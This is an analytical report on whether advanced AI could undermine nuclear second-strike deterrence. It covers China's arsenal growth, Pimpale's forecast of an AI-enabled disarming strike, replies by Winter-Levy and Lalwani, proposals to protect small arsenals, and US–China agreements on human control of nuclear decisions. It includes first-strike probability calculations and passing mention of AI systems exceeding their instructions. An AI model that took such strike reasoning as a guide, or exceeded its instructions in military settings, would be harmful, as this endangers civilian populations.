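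China is unlikely to match the American nuclear arsenal within five years, though some American officials think it wants to. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might achieve parity within four or five years. To match only the 1,770 warheads that the United States deploys, China would have to add about 230 a year for five years and deploy all its warheads. It has added about 47 a year since 2019, and the Pentagon reported that production had slowed. American agencies have overestimated the growth of China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s in 2020.

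China could seek coercive power without parity. Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* argues that China's medium-range forces are built for fighting a nuclear war in the region, because their missiles can hit aircraft carriers and American bases. These forces are the best evidence against a purely defensive explanation. China has about 300 launchers for one such missile, the DF-26, with perhaps 100 warheads, and the Pentagon thinks it is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. Small, accurate weapons add little to the survival of a force meant to retaliate against American cities. China could use them to deter American use of similar weapons in a war over Taiwan, or to threaten first use there. Cheng finds no exercises that rehearse first use, and cites Zhao's observation that Chinese missile crews train on the assumption that an enemy has already struck, including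 in conditions of radioactive contamination.

Domestic politics may explain the haste. Xi made the missile force a full military service in 2016, and Zhao argues that a closed circle chosen for loyalty has weakened debate about nuclear policy. Faulty silo lids fit this picture better than they fit a carefully planned deterrent. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also questions whether China still seeks only nuclear stability with the United States, given that Xi wants a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". But politics could affect the programme's speed and quality without being the reason for it.

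China's future choices should help to distinguish between these explanations. Growth well beyond 1,000 warheads would support the parity explanation, especially if China started producing plutonium for weapons again. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it now has enough material for about 1,000 warheads, but it would need more to add another 1,000 by 2035. Building many accurate low-yield weapons and holding exercises that began with Chinese first use would point to coercion. If most of the silos stayed empty for years while officials kept praising them, politics would look more important, although empty silos can also serve as decoys.

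If China were responding to AI-assisted surveillance in particular, it would probably put more effort into tunnels, convincing decoys, quieter submarines and less predictable movements, with more warheads as a secondary measure. Some of this would be hard to see from outside, because effective concealment also hides evidence of the effort.

Zhang's explanation also implies that the size of China's force will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. The clearest test would be for Washington to limit them and see whether China slowed its build-up. Washington is instead paying for Golden Dome and for satellites that track moving vehicles, so a continued Chinese build-up would be consistent with all three explanations.

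## Forecasts that far more capable AI will make a disarming strike possible

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible in the 2030s. He accepts that no state can find all of a rival's submarines today, but he thinks AI could make military research and production so cheap that one state could build better sensors, weapons and missile defences at the same time, before its rivals adapted. In a shorter version of the argument, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, he makes the case mainly in terms of cost.

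### The forecast at its strongest

The AI in Pimpale's scenario does most of the programming, design and office work for either the United States or China, faster than people and around the clock, but it needn't be superintelligent. Surveillance satellites and interceptors in orbit rely on known technology, so he thinks price has been the main obstacle to building enough of them.

Missile defence makes the argument much stronger, because the attacker no longer has to find every weapon. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and each launcher carries one warhead, it has a 12% chance of escaping retaliation without defences. If its interceptors also stop 96% of the warheads launched in response, that chance rises to 92%. With the same defences against 200 launchers, the chance would be 45%. The 96% figure is generous to the attacker because it assumes four interceptors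 per warhead, independent misses and no decoys. Even so, moderate improvements in several systems could help the attacker more than a near-perfect version of one.

Pimpale thinks the most feasible strike would come without warning in peacetime, while launchers were in their garrisons and most submarines were in port. The attacker would then hardly need to track launchers on the road. Such a strike would depend less on surveillance than on keeping months of preparation secret, since any leak could prompt the opponent to disperse its forces.

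Ten things would have to happen:

| What must happen | Pimpale's assessment |
|---|---|
| AI automates most software, design and office work | Likely by the mid-2030s |
| Military hardware becomes about ten times cheaper | Plausible, because engineers and office staff account for much of the cost |
| One state gains a large lead in AI and keeps it | Fairly likely, though he can't say which state |
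| Factories mass-produce the satellites and interceptors | The largest technical doubt |
| Weapons destroy the silos before the missiles leave | Among the most achievable parts, and the least dependent on AI |
| The attacker finds nearly all submarines at sea | Two to four years' work |
| It finds any launchers that have dispersed | Easier than finding submarines, but satellites take at least a year or two |
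| Missile defences stop what survives | Three to five years' work |
| The opponent fails to adapt in time | Depends on the size of the AI lead |
| Leaders decide to attack | More likely if small, accurate weapons kill fewer civilians |

If each of these had an independent 80% chance, all ten would happen about 11% of the time. The real chance could be much higher, because a large enough lead in AI would help with most of them.

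Pimpale supports the claim about cost with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take a little over a fifth. If AI did all this work for free, their costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of the present level, making their products two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, the remaining costs of production and launch would also have to fall by 68% to 80%. Pimpale points out that production and launch costs include engineering work too, and that a satellite component priced at over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That makes a large saving plausible, but a tenfold one would also require big changes in manufacturing.

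His example of missile defence depends on an even larger saving. He imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two weapons equally expensive, and the attacker would still need several interceptors for each warhead, though only for the missiles that its first strike missed.

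### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were more sceptical in an interview published by the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They think AI could help with every part of a disarming strike, but that the attacker would have to succeed at all the parts together, while the defender would need only a few surviving weapons.

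AI could find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Winter-Levy expects the results to remain uncertain, because navies can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys and use underwater sensors to guard their own boats. He considers AI better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and China's parades supply clear pictures of its launchers. Software could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. The defender could enlarge that area with cheap measures, such as netting over roads, decoys and faster driving.

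The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, where better tracking does not help an attacker. Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken such systems, perhaps by delaying retaliation while the attacker looks for more launchers. Missile defence software has to learn from examples to tell warheads from decoys, and a rival could corrupt those examples by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's, at a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

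*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, predicts that AI will speed up military research enormously. It estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile during its ascent, because most of them would be over other parts of the world at the time. At that rate, the 100,000 that Pimpale proposes could stop about 60 such missiles launched together, roughly one for each North Korean warhead. The essay concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, partly because China has its own AI industry, but that smaller nuclear powers are much more exposed to a disarming strike and to economic pressure from states with better AI.

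Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could weaken deterrence even though a perfect strike is unlikely. Many academics believe that destroying 90% of a large arsenal would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long followed the damage-limitation view, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI let the United States limit its losses in this way, or if an opponent merely believed it did, American threats to escalate would become more credible.

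A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how quickly restraint could weaken. A first strike pays only if success would be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 5, success must be worth more than 110 when its chance is 50%, more than 17 at 90%, and more than 6 at 99%. Most of the fall comes before success is anywhere near certain.

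### Intelligence without observations

If a missile crew draws lots to choose one of 20 shelters and no sensor records the move, even the best possible software has a 5% chance of identifying the right shelter, the same as a blind guess. More capable AI would help if the crew chose by habit, or if some other record contained a clue that analysts had overlooked.

Pimpale's forecast mostly withstands this objection, because he expects AI to help build more and better sensors. He accepts that the known ways of finding submarines have hard physical limits. His most speculative hope is a detector for neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off and no shielding can stop. One existing detector contains about 50,000 tonnes of water, and Pimpale says nobody knows whether a detector small enough for this purpose is physically possible.

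A breakthrough that made a disarming strike possible would change the argument, and people may be bad at predicting what a superintelligence could invent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't make a breakthrough likely in any particular decade.

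### Fast research and slow factories

AI agents are now crucial to building new AI systems, and Rendall and colleagues see this as a possible early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. Pimpale expects such a cycle to widen any lead, because a country with stronger AI could improve it faster than a rival with weaker AI.

Pimpale's forecast also depends on AI being good at engineering. He notes that AI's abilities have improved at roughly the same rate in different fields, that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and that Anthropic is training its models in electrical engineering.

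Faster research does less to speed up the steps that require building things. Suppose a satellite programme needs six years of design and software work and four years of construction, testing and launches. If AI did the design and software work ten times as fast, the programme would still take 4.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the programme would take four years. Pimpale acknowledges this limit, known as Amdahl's law. He also doubts that AI will easily learn manufacturing skills that workers have never written down.

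Slow construction can hurt the defender too. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even with very advanced AI, longer than the two to four years an attacker might need to find the old ones. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same concern about the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. Mobile launchers are easier to protect. Pimpale estimates that a state could cover roads and deploy decoys within months, before an attacker could put new satellites in orbit. A country that relied on a few submarines would have to change how it used them while waiting for better ones.

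The attacker's lead would also have to last. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but thinks an attacker would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a disarming force. Long before then, a rival seven months behind would have AI as good as the attacker had at the start. Pimpale expects the gap to widen as AI speeds up its own development and governments guard their secrets better. If AI's abilities keep growing exponentially, as he assumes, even a rival that stayed seven months behind would fall further behind in absolute terms. But the leader might not keep a useful advantage long enough to build a fleet of satellites.

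### AI for the side that hides

Small nuclear states can use AI without building the best models. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely downloadable models several years behind the leaders, but in December 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the strongest public ones. A government could run one on its own computers to look for habits that give its launchers away, or to test decoys against recognition software. It knows where its launchers are, so it can measure how well each disguise works. It would still have to guess what the attacker's secret sensors could record.

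Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his suggestion that AI could act as a "fog of war machine". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a similar contest over secret weapons programmes. In some of its scenarios, the means of building weapons in secret improve almost exponentially while detection improves in steps. Because the simulation assumes these growth rates, it shows only how the hiding side could win.

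Pimpale replies that each round of countermeasures would cost the defender more. Launchers might have to move into sealed tunnels or onto special covered roads, which would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. Even that force could be hard to destroy. If 20 launchers might be in any of 400 shelters, an attacker would need at least 400 warheads. The United States has that many, but India has only 190.

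### Trusting an untested system

Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. An attacker could test its system against its own launchers, but 100 successes in a row would still be compatible with a 3% failure rate. At that rate, the attacker would have only a 54% chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a small force. A 99% chance would require a 99.95% success rate against each launcher, and the attacker would need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be confident of that rate.

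A small doubt about the whole system matters more than the error rate in trials. In the formula above, a strike with a 99% chance of success had to be worth more than 6. If the president believed there was a one-in-five chance that the opponent had fooled the whole system, the chance of success would fall to 79%, and the strike would have to be worth more than 33.

Leaders may not be this careful. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. The report about the Chinese ship shows that officials can act on a false AI-assisted finding.

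When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy thinks American leaders feared another war and expected the public to oppose a surprise attack. The same concerns would probably still restrain a president in peacetime, though less so in a crisis.

### Acting before the capability exists

Pimpale thinks a state that expects to fall behind could do most to preserve its deterrent by acting early, before its rival's lead has grown and the new satellites and interceptors are in place. It might build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning, threaten its rival's satellites or sabotage the rival's AI projects. Governments can react to what a system might become. For example, China objected to an American missile defence system in South Korea that had an obvious use against North Korea, because it feared the system might also help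 distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks may fail to stop the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might risk it to avoid permanent inferiority.

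A small nuclear state has little chance of stopping American or Chinese AI research, so it would probably change its own forces. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect threatened states to take serious risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy points out that even driving launchers faster to make them harder to target would make accidents more likely.

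Progress in software could worsen these fears, because a government might miss a breakthrough or wrongly assume that one had happened.

### Signs that would favour each side

| What to watch | Would favour Pimpale | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Military production | Satellites and interceptors cost a tenth as much and enter service soon after design | AI does most of the design, but prices and delays barely change |
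| The gap in AI | The leader is years ahead | Rivals remain months behind |
| Trials against evasive crews | Trackers follow nearly every launcher for days despite decoys | Crews escape with cheap equipment |
| Underwater drones | Large fleets follow quiet submarines for whole patrols | Drones remain few and short of energy |

Larger arsenals and higher alert levels would be weaker evidence, because they show what governments fear or want and may have causes other than AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are already investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, mainly because of the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up.

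Satellites and interceptors are easier to count than improvements in software, but Pimpale warns that a state could disguise some military satellites as commercial ones. Trials against crews trying to hide would provide the best evidence, but governments will probably keep the results secret.

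## Proposals to keep small arsenals secure

Stronger states could make small arsenals safer by no longer seeking the ability to destroy them. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, recommend that the United States take this approach with China. Under MAD, or mutual assured destruction, each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser and Fetter think that trying to escape MAD would bring the United States few benefits and make nuclear war more likely.

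### The dispute over damage limitation

Lieber and Press took the other side in a 2009 Foreign Affairs article. They argued that the United States needs accurate, low-yield weapons that could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces without killing millions of people, because enemies may not believe a threat to destroy their cities.

The argument matters most for allies. China might doubt that an American president would risk Los Angeles to defend Tokyo. If the United States could destroy most of China's missiles, it would risk less, its threats would be easier to believe, and Japan would have less reason to build its own nuclear weapons. Glaser and Fetter accept that damage limitation can strengthen deterrence in this way, but they think the United States doesn't need it. They argue that American and Japanese conventional forces can stop China from winning a major war, and that the risk of such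 a war turning nuclear helps deter China anyway. China's conventional forces have grown since 2016, so this part of their case is probably weaker now.

The technical part has become stronger. In 2016 China had about 25 mobile missiles that could reach American cities. Glaser and Fetter assumed that all of them would survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis, that 80% would launch successfully, and that the United States would fire two interceptors at each warhead, with each interceptor having a 30% chance of hitting. The table applies their calculation to the 104 launchers of the same family that China has now, assuming one warhead per missile and 44 interceptors.

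| | 2016 | 2026, if all launchers survive | 2026, if a quarter survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles left after an American strike | 25 | 104 | 26 |
| Successful launches | 20 | 83 | 21 |
| Warheads intercepted | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Warheads that reach the United States | 10 | 72 | 10 |

The United States could now destroy three-quarters of these launchers and still suffer as much retaliation as in the 2016 example. Glaser and Fetter estimate that ten warheads on the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

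That prospect would deter almost any president from starting a war, but damage limitation could still appeal to one who was sure that war was coming. One way to judge its value, which Glaser and Fetter mention, is to weigh the damage avoided against any increase in the chance of war. If a capability cuts the damage from D1 to D2 but raises the chance of nuclear war from p1 to p2, it lowers the expected damage only if p2 × D2 is less than p1 × D1. A capability that cut the loss from 40 cities to ten would be worth having unless it made war at least four times as likely. If it cut the loss only to 30, a one-third rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure these chances, but the comparison shows why a modest capability is harder to justify than one that prevents most of the damage.

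Green and Long, who had studied the Cold War hunt for Soviet submarines, replied that damage limitation in a long arms race is far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter concluded, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy. China's larger force has since strengthened Glaser and Fetter's argument, while cheaper radar satellites and AI have strengthened Green and Long's. *Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks, goes further than Glaser and Fetter and recommends that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, nuclear command systems and enemy leaders altogether, in Russia as well as China.

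The case for restraint is harder to make for North Korea. Glaser and Fetter think China can defeat American efforts if it operates its missiles well, so the United States would mostly be giving up a capability it can't keep. North Korea has far fewer weapons, a much smaller country to hide them in and no comparable means of protecting them. An argument for restraint there would have to depend more on the danger that a frightened government fires first.

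### Limits on tracking submarines and launchers

A government that accepted the case for restraint would still have to decide which activities to stop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired American general who ran Project Maven in its early years, warns that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

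During the Cold War, some arms-control specialists suggested sanctuaries where missile submarines could patrol without foreign navies hunting them. China could listen for intruders in a sanctuary near its own coast, but it could miss a very quiet submarine and so could not be sure that foreign navies were staying out. A sanctuary would also narrow the area an adversary had to search. At the search rate used earlier, four drones with magnetic sensors could scan a sanctuary of 100,000 square kilometres every day unless China shot them down. The US Navy would object because Chinese attack submarines could shelter there too. Britain and France would gain little because their submarines rely on having a whole ocean to hide in.

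To protect mobile launchers, an agreement could cap the number of radar satellites or require their owners to switch off the radars over an agreed area for part of each day. The second limit would be unusually easy to check, because radar satellites have to transmit and receivers on the ground can detect the pulses. In a two-hour pause, a launcher could drive up to 80 kilometres, enlarging the search area to about 20,000 square kilometres, which might reduce the fear of being found. But cameras don't transmit, so the receivers couldn't show whether optical satellites were still watching. The pause would also hide tanks and conventional missiles, and the United States is paying for these satellites mainly to find such targets.

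### Keep-out zones around satellites

Another proposal would ban satellites from coming within a set distance of another country's most important satellites, such as those that warn of missile attacks. The aim is to prevent a surprise attack in orbit that blinds a government or cuts its communications just before a nuclear strike.

Ayala Arboleda (2026) reports in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* that none of the satellites believed to relay nuclear launch orders or warn of missile attacks is in low orbit. This makes the zones more practical. Many communication and warning satellites fly about 36,000 kilometres up, where they stay above one spot on Earth. Zones reaching 100 kilometres to either side of ten such satellites would take up less than 1% of that orbit. A satellite approaching at 10 metres a second would take nearly three hours to get from the edge of a zone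 to its centre, giving the owner time to protest or move its satellite.

Telescopes and radars can follow satellites at that height, so other states could see most violations. But the zones wouldn't stop jamming, lasers, cyber attacks or missiles fired from the ground. They also wouldn't help states such as Pakistan or North Korea, which have no warning satellites to protect.

Keep-out zones would help China trust its warning system, but they wouldn't make its launchers harder to find. Zones around low-orbit radar satellites could even help the searcher by protecting the satellites used to find launchers. These zones would also be almost unworkable, because low-orbit satellites constantly cross each other's paths at several kilometres a second.

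### What American and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the dialogue has produced parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes new proposals that two participants published in September.

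Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack a nuclear command system. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same words for very different levels of automation.

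These rules address AI systems that malfunction or exceed their instructions. A government would still be free to order the same cyber attack deliberately, which is what a state worried about a disarming strike has most reason to fear. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a victim that found malicious code in its network could study what the code did but couldn't tell from it whether a person had approved its use.

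A broader rule could forbid any intrusion into nuclear command networks, including spying, because a defender might mistake espionage for preparations to attack. But each side would have to give up valuable intelligence and rely on imperfect inspections of its own networks to catch the other cheating. The rule might still make officials more reluctant to approve an intrusion, because they would face worse consequences if it were discovered.

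Jiang's other main proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that an unusual operation was an accident, or that it was still investigating. The record of such calls isn't encouraging. Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which could take days, far longer than a missile's flight.

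A hotline could correct a false report if someone answered in time, but it would do little to reassure a state about surveillance, because an attacker tracking every launcher would also say that nothing unusual was happening.

### What the governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. But in February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported at a summit in Spain, according to *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (RealClearWire, 2026). In May, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let specialists from both sides start work on AI in nuclear operations.

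After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. This came close to Jiang's hotline, although neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

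Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration doesn't mention AI, satellites, tracking or nuclear command. The dialogue could take up these subjects later, but it includes only the countries with the three largest arsenals. North Korea may also see talks on proliferation as a threat to its own weapons.

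The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The difference could matter a great deal, because choosing where to point a satellite is a military decision but not a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

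Human control limits who may order an attack. If AI found all 20 of a small state's launchers, a president could order a strike on them without breaking the 2024 agreement or the new one. Small arsenals benefit from a lower risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but even that is hard for outsiders to confirm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains that the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Congress can question officials about this, but Beijing can't. A person who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy the wording of such commitments. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, an interviewer asks whether they are credible when it is so hard to verify how a state uses AI in nuclear command.

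### Why restraint is so hard to verify

Any limit on surveillance would also affect the satellites' other uses, such as tracking tanks and warning of missile attacks. A state with poorer warning would be more likely to misjudge an attack. Ayala Arboleda adds that nuclear and conventional equipment sometimes share a satellite, and that private companies increasingly operate satellites for the military. An agreement between governments would have to bind those companies too, or a state could buy images from them that it had promised not to take itself.

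Arms control depends on satellites, because they let each side count the other's weapons. But counting launchers takes only an occasional photograph, while tracking a moving one takes a new look every few minutes. The 1991 START treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union ask each other to display mobile launchers in the open at a base, where a satellite could photograph them before they went back into hiding. A treaty could in principle allow occasional photographs and restrict surveillance frequent enough for tracking. The obstacle is that armies also need such frequent surveillance to follow tanks in a conventional war.

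Software is harder to limit than satellites. Engineers could train a program that recognises tanks to recognise launchers by giving it more pictures, without changing any satellites. Inspectors who examined the program would learn nothing about later updates or copies on other computers. A government could also comply with a limit for years while storing images, then search them in a crisis for the bases and routines that reveal where launchers are.

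Limits on large, visible equipment may therefore do more to protect a small arsenal, even if they don't restrict surveillance. In the earlier example, missile defences raised an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from a force of 20 launchers from 12% to 92%. Other states could count interceptor silos, and probably interceptors in orbit, far more easily than they could check a promise about image recognition. A cap on interceptors would make missing one or two launchers much more dangerous for the attacker, though it wouldn't make the launchers harder to find.

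A small state would also have to consider what it might reveal in return. If an attacker has located 20 launchers and doesn't know whether the state has 20 or 30, it can't be sure a strike would disarm the state. A treaty that required the state to declare its launchers, and let satellites confirm the number, would remove that doubt. This would be less risky for China than for North Korea, because knowing the size of a large force doesn't make it much easier to destroy.
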